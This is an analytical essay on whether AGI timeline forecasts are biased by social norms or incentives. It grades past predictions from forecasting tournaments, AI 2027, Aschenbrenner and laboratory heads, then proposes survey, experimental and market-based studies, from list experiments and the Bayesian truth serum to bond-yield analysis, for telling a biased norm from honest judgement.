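The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This counts somewhat against the incentive argument, since the people with more at stake in AI were closer to the truth. It also fits poorly with the idea that fear of ridicule made experts too cautious, because the superforecasters were even more cautious despite having no standing in the field to lose. However, experts who join a tournament about existential risk are not typical machine-learning researchers.

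The experts may also have done better because they expected more from technology. In the same tournament, climate experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to cost \$3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters expected \$4.50, but it cost \$7.50. In each case the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology.

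Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a formula that continued the current trend. Accuracy was also unrelated to forecasters' views of the long-term risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts seems to be making the same mistake again. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel has started to adjust. In spring 2026, its experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier, according to the institute.

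### Forecasters who expected AGI soon

The groups discussed so far had fairly long or mixed timelines. Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress that year, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that its effects would be extremely bad. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

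| Measure | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
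| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were too high on SWE-bench and public concern, too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and almost exactly right on the other two. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models to "high", which it did. Few groups expected faster progress than these forecasters, yet the companies' revenue was nearly double their forecast. If their community had been exaggerating progress in general, one would expect their revenue forecast to have been too high.

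The *AI 2027* scenario went further than these forecasters and got more wrong. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of actual events with the pace the scenario predicted. For example, if the scenario allowed eight months for something that took twelve, events moved at 67% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
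| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | \$18 billion | about \$20 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a \$500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding tasks AI can do with 80% reliability | the April 2025 model's central path | 1.04 times the forecast pace |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | 1.9 times by end of 2026 | behind pace at end of 2025 |

Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, but that figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so Kokotajlo and Lifland's team averaged by category to keep these from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. The coding-task result also looks much worse, at 0.66, when measured against the graph the team first published, which contained an error. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70 to 90% of what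 was predicted.

Some of the shortfall came from a revised estimate of the starting point. One of the scenario's authors, replying to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, said the research speed-up scored so badly mostly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was helping at the outset, and less because it had grown slowly.

Faulty tests may explain part of the SWE-bench result, both here and in the AI Digest survey. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so 88% was a very high score to expect from a model that hadn't memorised the answers.

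A pace of 65% is a clear miss towards early dates, but it is a small miss compared with Simon's. The scenario's AI begins to improve itself very quickly in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace this would take

$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months}$$

and so begin in December 2027. That is still far earlier than almost any machine-learning survey would suggest, and the fact that the scenario was too fast in 2025 gives no support to a forecast of 2045.

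Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had also predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his eight main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fall away, as clearly wrong. The deadline for his AGI prediction is the end of 2027.

### What the laboratory heads said

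The heads of the laboratories have made a few claims with dates that have now passed.

| Who and when | Claim | Date due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), August 2023 | A model that seems like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away | August 2026 | Arguably right, though there is no agreed test |
| Elon Musk (xAI), April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | April 2026 | Wrong |
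| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | In 2025 the first AI agents may join the workforce and materially change what companies produce | December 2025 | Partly right, mainly in programming |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it in twelve | September 2025, March 2026 | Too early |
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI's goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 | September 2026 | Reached, by OpenAI's own measurements |

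Of these forecasts, only Musk's is about AGI. In January 2026 he said that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of that year.

In October 2025 Amodei said that the 90% figure already held within Anthropic, but the company later reported a lower one. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code at over 80% in May 2026. Few companies can have relied on AI more, so his forecast was too early for software in general. But he was right that the share would rise sharply, since at Anthropic it had been in the low single digits before February 2025.

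Altman's claim about agents is harder to grade. AI Futures Project notes that general-purpose agents struggled to find users in 2025, while Anthropic's coding agent was earning over \$500 million a year, at an annualised rate, by September. His "research intern" was a goal that OpenAI could both work towards and judge for itself. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help.

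The clear misses in this list were too early, as we would expect from the incentive argument. But three of the claims contain a "may" or a "could" that makes them nearly impossible to refute, and the list is not a fair sample because these are famous claims. If an executive had said in 2023 that AI would *not* do something by 2025, the claim would have attracted less attention, and people would be less likely to remember it now.

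### Why the errors don't settle it

Forecasters can be wrong about benchmarks without being wrong about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to take decades, because she thinks the benchmarks leave out most of what makes human work difficult. Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland disagree about AGI partly for this reason, so their AGI dates could stay just as far apart even if both were right about every benchmark for the next three years.

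Errors on related questions also tend to go together, so we should count them as fewer than they look. If $n$ errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty misses with a correlation of 0.4 are worth 2.3, and with a correlation of 0.3 they are worth three.

The four outcomes that surprised the superforecasters were correlated, because rapid improvement in language models would make all four likely at once. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, which would be strong evidence of bad judgement. If they always happened together or not at all, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. A result with those odds (about one in 43) is unlucky but not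 astonishing. The five milestones that ChatGPT reached should likewise be counted as closer to one surprise than to five.

Honest forecasters can also be wrong because they all relied on the same bad evidence. Cotra's 2020 report, which many people in the safety community deferred to, assumed that algorithmic improvements would make AI training 30% more efficient each year. The true rate was about 200%, according to a retrospective by Scott Alexander that a reader quotes in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, efficiency would grow about fourfold at the assumed rate and more than 240-fold at the true rate. Cotra took her number mainly from a paper about a single older, easier task on which progress was slower. Her smaller errors happened to be in the same direction.

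All of this could have happened without a norm against short timelines. But Alexander also notes that Cotra had rounded the rate down for reasons that others might have used to round it up. A community's idea of a sensible answer could easily influence a judgement like that, and we can't tell from the size of the final error whether it did.

Another problem is that only early AGI forecasts can have been proved wrong so far. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040, and that in 1990 a thousand unbiased researchers gave dates spread evenly on both sides of that year. By 2026, the forecasts of 2010 and 2020 have been proved wrong, but those of 2060 and 2070 have not. A historian who collected the expired predictions would find that every one was too early, even if the researchers had leaned heavily towards late dates. Most of the evidence that AGI predictions are always too early has this problem. The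 1972 survey partly avoids it because it also counted people who gave late dates, and its median date has passed.

Old forecasts are also often too vague to grade, as Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* when he looked for track records of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. With AGI, people also disagree about whether it has already arrived. Some academics argued in *Nature* that AI systems already have general intelligence. By that standard, every forecast date after 2026 is too late, including the 2061 that AI Impacts' first survey group gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), unless that forecast is judged by HLMI's stricter definition.

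## Which studies could tell a biased norm from an honest judgement?

Forecasts can be wrong for many reasons, so even a long list of errors is weak evidence of a norm. In the 2019 exchange, Scott Alexander suggested testing for one more directly by asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Nobody seems to have published such a survey about AGI timelines, although it would be fairly cheap and psychologists have run a very similar survey of their own profession.

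In a 2024 study, Cory Clark and colleagues asked 470 US psychology professors about ten conclusions that many in the field consider taboo. Professors who were more confident that a conclusion was true also said they were more reluctant to share their views on it. Tenured professors held back as much as untenured ones, so job security doesn't seem to remove the reluctance.

A survey about AGI could ask half of the respondents to imagine saying that it will probably exist by 2030, and the other half to imagine saying that it probably won't exist before 2060. They would rate how uncomfortable they would feel saying this in a paper, in a job interview and to a journalist. Asking about only one of these statements would repeat the fault that Alexander found in Taylor's essay, because people might be just as uncomfortable making the other.

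Researchers may feel uncomfortable stating their timelines for reasons other than a norm, such as disliking the term AGI or worrying that explaining a short timeline would help somebody build AGI. They may also fear a penalty that nobody would impose. Most of the psychologists opposed punishing colleagues for their conclusions, yet almost all of them worried about social sanctions if they stated their own beliefs. A survey of discomfort could therefore show that researchers hold back, but not whether they have good reason to.

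### Hiding one opinion in a list

A researcher who finds an opinion embarrassing may also be embarrassed to admit that. A list experiment avoids this problem because respondents never have to say whether they hold a particular opinion. The organisers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees four neutral statements, perhaps about whether conferences have grown too large or whether reviewers deserve payment. The other group sees the same four plus "AGI will probably exist by 2036". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so an answer of "three" doesn't reveal which three.

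Suppose the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3. Random assignment makes the groups otherwise alike, so the difference of 0.4 comes from the added statement, and about 40% of respondents must agree with it. If only 28% say they agree when asked openly, about 12% of respondents are hiding their agreement.

With 790 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the 40% is

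$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{790} + \frac{1^2}{790}} \approx 0.05$$

or about five points, so the true figure could easily be 30% or 50%. The open question has a sampling error too, and the hidden share could be anywhere from about 2 to 22 points. Two groups of 790 make 1,580 people, exactly the number of responses that AI Impacts analysed in its latest round. A survey of that size could only just detect a gap of twelve points.

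The real gap may be smaller. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed thirty years of list experiments in 2020 and found that people's reluctance to answer honestly usually distorted the results by less than ten points, even on sensitive subjects. Halving the standard error would take four times as many people, or 6,320, but the largest AI Impacts round had 2,778. A null result from a survey of ordinary size would therefore not rule out a norm with a modest effect.

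The organisers should also choose the four neutral statements so that few people would accept or reject all of them, because anyone who accepts all four and answers "five" reveals that she accepts the AGI statement too. They should also run a second version with "AGI will probably not exist before 2060". A single version could detect a norm favouring short timelines or one favouring long timelines, but not both.

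### Rewarding honest answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, proposed a way to reward people for honesty even when nobody can check their answers. His method, the Bayesian truth serum, asks each person for an answer and for a guess at how many others will give each answer. It then pays most for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If a share $x_k$ of respondents give answer $k$ and their average prediction was $y_k$ (a geometric average), everyone who gave that answer receives

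$$\ln\frac{x_k}{y_k}$$

plus a separate reward for predicting well. Suppose 40% say that AGI will probably exist by 2036, but everyone had predicted 25%. Those who said so score $\ln(0.40/0.25) \approx 0.47$, and those who disagreed score $\ln(0.60/0.75) \approx -0.22$.

Honesty is the best strategy because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who expects AGI by 2036 will usually guess that this view is more common than other people guess it is. She should therefore expect it to turn out surprisingly common, so she does best to report it. This works only if she expects most other people to be honest too.

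In a 2012 study, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method on psychologists. They emailed 5,964 of them at major American universities to ask whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 responded. Everyone answered anonymously, and the researchers donated to charity on each person's behalf. They told the truth-serum group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were.

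| Practice | Admitted, ordinary survey | Admitted, truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some of a study's measures out of the paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive had a larger effect on answers about practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if it overcame shame. But only the two middle rows passed the study's strict test for statistical significance, and the largest shift was eight percentage points. John and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of the payment from that of asking people to be truthful. The wording of the questions mattered too. When Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz put reworded questions to German psychologists, the estimated rate of leaving out measures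 was below 10%.

The study assumed that a higher rate of confession was a more honest one, since few people confess to misconduct they haven't committed. Nobody knows in advance which AGI timelines researchers are embarrassed to admit, but the survey could reveal this. If researchers give earlier dates when honesty is rewarded, they were hiding short timelines, and if they give later dates, they were hiding long ones. The survey would need little new design, because Michael and colleagues already asked language researchers for both of the answers that the scoring uses. One worry is that AI researchers are especially likely to look up the scoring formula and try to beat it.

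John and colleagues asked another question that would suit AGI well: what share of the people who had done each thing would admit it? Researchers could estimate how many of their colleagues who expect AGI by 2036 would say so openly. If the answer is 70%, and 28% of the field does say so, the true share would be

$$\frac{0.28}{0.70} = 40\%$$

If this matched the figure from a list experiment, both would be more believable, because the two methods depend on different assumptions.

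### The same paper with a different date

Surveys can show that researchers hide their views, but a norm also requires that somebody penalises those who express them. Experimenters could test for penalties by giving reviewers the same paper in three versions. In a paper on testing AI systems, for example, the introduction might say that AGI is likely by 2030, say that it is likely by 2070, or give no date.

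Psychology and medicine have close precedents. In 1977 Michael Mahoney reported an experiment in which 75 journal reviewers received manuscripts with identical methods but different results. The reviewers judged the manuscripts much more harshly when the results contradicted the theory they favoured. In 2010 Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues reported a similar trial with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. Publication was recommended by 97% of those who read a version in which a treatment made a difference, and by 80% of those who read a version in which it made none. Reviewers also scored the methods section higher in the first version, though it was the same in both.

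If the 2030 version of the AI paper scored worse than the 2070 version, that would suggest reviewers penalise short timelines. If both scored worse than the undated version, reviewers probably dislike forecasts of any kind. That would fit Martin Ford's 2018 interviews, in which most participants wouldn't give a year on the record.

A lower score for the 2030 version still wouldn't prove a norm. A reviewer who thinks AGI is fifty years away has an honest reason to doubt a paper that assumes it is four years away. So the experimenters should also collect the reviewers' own timelines, preferably some weeks earlier so that reviewers don't guess the purpose. If reviewers who privately expect AGI by 2032 mark down the 2030 version more than the 2070 one, disagreement can't explain it, and they are probably enforcing a view they don't share. This design separates a norm from an honest judgement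 more directly than any of the others.

It would take a lot of reviewers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two versions, when scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, each version needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

reviewers. If scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the penalty is 0.3 points, that makes 392 per version, or almost 1,200 in all. The crucial comparison uses only the reviewers with short timelines, so if they are a third of the total, the trial needs about 3,500. The largest AI conferences have many thousands of reviewers, and computer scientists have experimented on real reviewing before. At the WSDM conference in 2017, the organisers let half of the reviewers see the authors' names, and those reviewers were more favourable to papers from famous authors and leading universities.

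Hiring committees could likewise receive matched applications that differ only in the AGI date given in the research statement. Earlier studies of gender bias in academic hiring suggest that one trial would not be enough. In 2012 Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues asked 127 science professors to assess an application for a laboratory manager's job, and the professors rated the applicant as more competent under a man's name than under a woman's. In 2015 Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci found that professors choosing between hypothetical candidates for assistant professorships preferred women by about two to one. The studies differed in the job, the materials and the strength of the candidates. A trial on timelines should therefore cover several kinds of job and run separately in university departments, frontier laboratories and safety nonprofits, where the preferred dates may differ.

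### Whether beliefs themselves are bent

Bias in what people believe is harder to study, but random assignment can detect it even if we don't know which AGI date the evidence supports. If two randomly assigned groups read the same evidence and reach different conclusions, something other than the evidence caused the difference.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues used this approach in a 1995 study of a lawsuit over a road accident. Students played the plaintiff or the defendant, and could earn money by accurately guessing what a judge had awarded. When they knew their side before reading the evidence, the plaintiffs' guesses were about \$18,500 higher than the defendants'. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about \$6,900. Knowing their side while reading evidently changed how they interpreted the evidence, even though they were paid for accuracy.

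An AGI version could give researchers the same technical evidence. Half would learn before reading it that they must later defend a forecast in front of their colleagues, and the other half would learn this only after reading. All would then give a confidential forecast. If the group told before reading gave later dates, the expected reaction of colleagues would have influenced what they believed as well as what they said. Replacing the audience with a payment that depends on an early or late date would test the incentive argument instead. A small effect would be hard to interpret, because an hour in a laboratory can't reproduce the influence of ten years in a career.

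Following people through job changes would come closer to real life. Suppose a panel begins with doctoral students, and some later join frontier laboratories. Over three years the joiners' median moves from 2040 to 2034, while the median of people who had similar offers and declined them moves from 2040 to 2037. The estimated effect of joining is

$$(2034 - 2040) - (2037 - 2040) = -3 \text{ years}$$

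But staff at a laboratory also see unreleased models, so the three years could come from better information. The panel could separate the two explanations by asking employees again after they sell their shares, when they would have much less financial stake but the same knowledge. Public departures can't separate them, because too few people leave publicly and those who do are unusual.

The panel would have to start following researchers well before they join a laboratory. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia showed in 2016 that credit analysts who went to work for a company they rated had inflated its rating before they moved. They detected this by comparing the ratings with another agency's for the same company. A researcher who hopes to work at a laboratory could also begin to share its outlook a year or two before she applies, and a study that started on her first day would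 miss the change.

Sudden changes in funding offer another test. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with a fund that had quickly become a major source of money for AI safety. Comparing the forecasts of people who depended on the fund with those of people who didn't would be a natural experiment, except that OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and the two groups may have reacted to it differently. Grant lotteries would allow a cleaner comparison. The British Academy has used one since 2022 to choose among applications that its reviewers consider good enough. If a funder of AGI research did the same, only luck would separate the winners from the losers, and a survey a year later could compare their timelines, provided that losers who had left the field also answered.

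Scored forecasts could also help if organisers recruited people with opposite stakes, recorded those stakes before the questions closed, and asked about many events that didn't all depend on the same advance. Past tournaments compared broad groups such as experts and superforecasters, who differ in much more than what they stand to gain.

### Bets, savings and loans

Economists often trust what people do with their money more than what they say. This evidence is less reliable for beliefs about AGI, because AGI could change what money is worth.

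Take a researcher who thinks there is a probability $p$ that AGI will exist by 2036, and who can bet on it at even odds. If AGI arrives, she expects to be either dead or so rich that an extra dollar will be worth only a fraction $m$ of what it is worth to her otherwise. She should take the bet only if

$$pm > 1 - p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+m}$$

If $m$ is 0.1, she needs to be more than 91% sure. At 80% she should refuse, and would do better to bet against AGI, since she would win in the world where money is still useful. A shortage of people willing to bet on short timelines is therefore weak evidence that people who claim to hold them are insincere.

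Paying the believer in advance solves this. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky \$100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back \$200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. This amounts to a loan that he repays only if the world survives. If he could have invested the money at 2% above inflation for those 13 years, he would break even at a probability of doom of

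$$1 - \frac{1.02^{13}}{2} \approx 35\%$$

But if Yudkowsky would otherwise have borrowed at 5.5% above inflation, the break-even probability is about zero, and his accepting the bet is almost no evidence of what he believed. The sum was also small enough for other motives to matter. For example, Yudkowsky joked that he hoped to exploit Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 essay that a person who sincerely holds very short timelines should save less and borrow more, whether she expects extinction or great wealth. For example, if she sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct in a year and borrows \$10 for that year at no interest, she expects to repay only \$5 on average. Borrowing would look attractive to her at any interest rate below 100%.

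This reasoning doesn't hold for everyone who expects AGI soon. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which the income from automated work goes to whoever controls the AI systems, and households that are richer when the technology arrives control more of those systems. People who expect this have a reason to build up wealth beforehand. So an AI researcher who puts nothing into her pension and one who saves half her salary may both expect AGI in 2030. A study of researchers' savings would still need self-reports, which it was meant to replace, to find out what kind of future they were preparing for.

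### What interest rates can show

Bond markets are attractive as evidence because a bond trader risks money by being wrong and doesn't have to worry about being laughed at by AI researchers. The essay of January 2023, which won the Open Philanthropy contest, starts from a standard equation for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation):

$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

Here $\rho$ is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might die, $g$ is the expected growth rate, and $\sigma$ is how much people want to even out their spending over time. People who expect to be dead or very rich have little reason to save, so lenders become scarce and the interest rate rises. If $\rho$ is 1% and $\sigma$ is 1, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

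Chow and colleagues calculated what 30-year real interest rates should be, depending on when investors expect transformative AI. In their argument, transformative AI either causes economic growth of 30% a year or kills everyone.

| Investors' timeline | Effect on the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points higher |
| 45% chance by 2043 (close to Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about 3 points higher |
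| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points higher |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points higher |

The actual American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors either had long timelines or were badly mistaken, and that anyone who disagreed with investors could profit by betting that rates would rise. Paul Christiano had written that he had made such a bet. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), supported the link between expected growth and interest rates with data that included long-term inflation forecasts for 89 countries.

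One reply on the Effective Altruism Forum used the repayment problem to question whether interest rates reflect informed expectations about AGI. In its example, a machine pays \$100 the day after transformative AI arrives, when the money is useless to its owner. Nobody would want to own the machine on the last day, so nobody should buy it the day before, or at any earlier time. By the same reasoning, well-informed investors would have no reason to bet on rising rates unless they expected ordinary savers to recognise in time that transformative AI was coming. The rate would then reflect the expectations of tens of millions of savers who may never have thought about AGI.

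A commenter answered that money would still matter, since someone with a trillion dollars might want a quadrillion. The reply's writer pointed out that this undermines the original argument too, because people have less reason to stop saving if extra wealth is still valuable after AGI. That seems right. Another commenter knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it by buying AI shares, where they expected better returns, and taking out cheap 30-year mortgages. So short timelines may show up in share prices first, although high share prices could equally reflect hopes of ordinary profits.

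Later evidence has made bond yields harder to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier. Investors seem to have reacted to AI progress, but the simple theory predicts that yields should rise when people become more confident of explosive growth or extinction.

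Andrews and Farboodi list several possible reasons for the fall in yields. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save a lot, or may make the government's debt safer. Their simplest model instead implies that investors lowered their expectations of growth, or of an extreme outcome, after each release. They say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates the question with evidence that yields fell after releases of closed AI models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download.

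By March 2026 the American 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years, as Halperin noted in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). A rise of 1.15 points since the end of 2022 would have cut the price of a typical long-dated bond by very roughly a fifth, so anyone who bet on higher rates in response to the essay probably made money. Their gains wouldn't show that they were right about AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found that news about AI did not explain the recent rise in the underlying level of interest rates.

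Halperin still thinks interest rates are far too low for investors to expect 30% growth soon, and this is fairly convincing because the predicted effect on rates is so large. But a person could expect AGI by 2032 and also expect regulation, slow adoption and energy shortages to keep growth at 5%, and Halperin says growth of that size would be hard to detect in interest rates. For studying norms, bond yields provide at most an outside estimate to compare with researchers' dates. A large gap would show that investors and researchers disagree, but not which group is biased.

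### What each study would find

The table shows what results to expect in a community whose norm favours short timelines, one whose norm favours long timelines, and one with no norm about timelines.

| Study | Norm favours short timelines | Norm favours long timelines | No norm | What could confound it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort survey | People are more uncomfortable saying "not before 2060" | People are more uncomfortable saying "by 2030" | Equal discomfort | Dislike of the term AGI; fear of penalties nobody would impose |
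| List experiment | More agree with the late date in the list than openly | More agree with the early date in the list than openly | List and open answers match | Small samples; people who agree with every statement |
| Truth serum | Dates become later when honesty pays | Dates become earlier when honesty pays | No change | Respondents who try to beat the scoring |
| Papers or applications with different dates | The late version scores worse, even with assessors who expect AGI late | The early version scores worse, even with assessors who expect AGI soon | Assessors penalise only dates they disagree with | One date may look more out of place in the text |
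| Audience announced before reading the evidence | Confidential forecasts become earlier | Confidential forecasts become later | No change | A brief experiment is a weak imitation of a career |
| Panel through job changes | Dates move earlier after people join the community | Dates move later after people join | Joiners and similar non-joiners change alike | Inside information; changes that begin before the move |
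| Grant lottery | Winners' dates move earlier than losers' | Winners' dates move later than losers' | No difference | Winners learn more about AGI; losers stop answering |
| Scored forecasts | Members repeatedly expect milestones too early | Members repeatedly expect milestones too late | No consistent lean | Outcomes that share one cause; milestones that reveal little about AGI |
| Prepaid bets and loans | People state earlier dates than their borrowing implies | People state later dates than their borrowing implies | The two match | Credit limits; different views of what money will be worth |
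| Interest rates | Researchers' dates are earlier than investors' | Researchers' dates are later than investors' | The two roughly match | Investors may be wrong; economists disagree about how AI affects yields |
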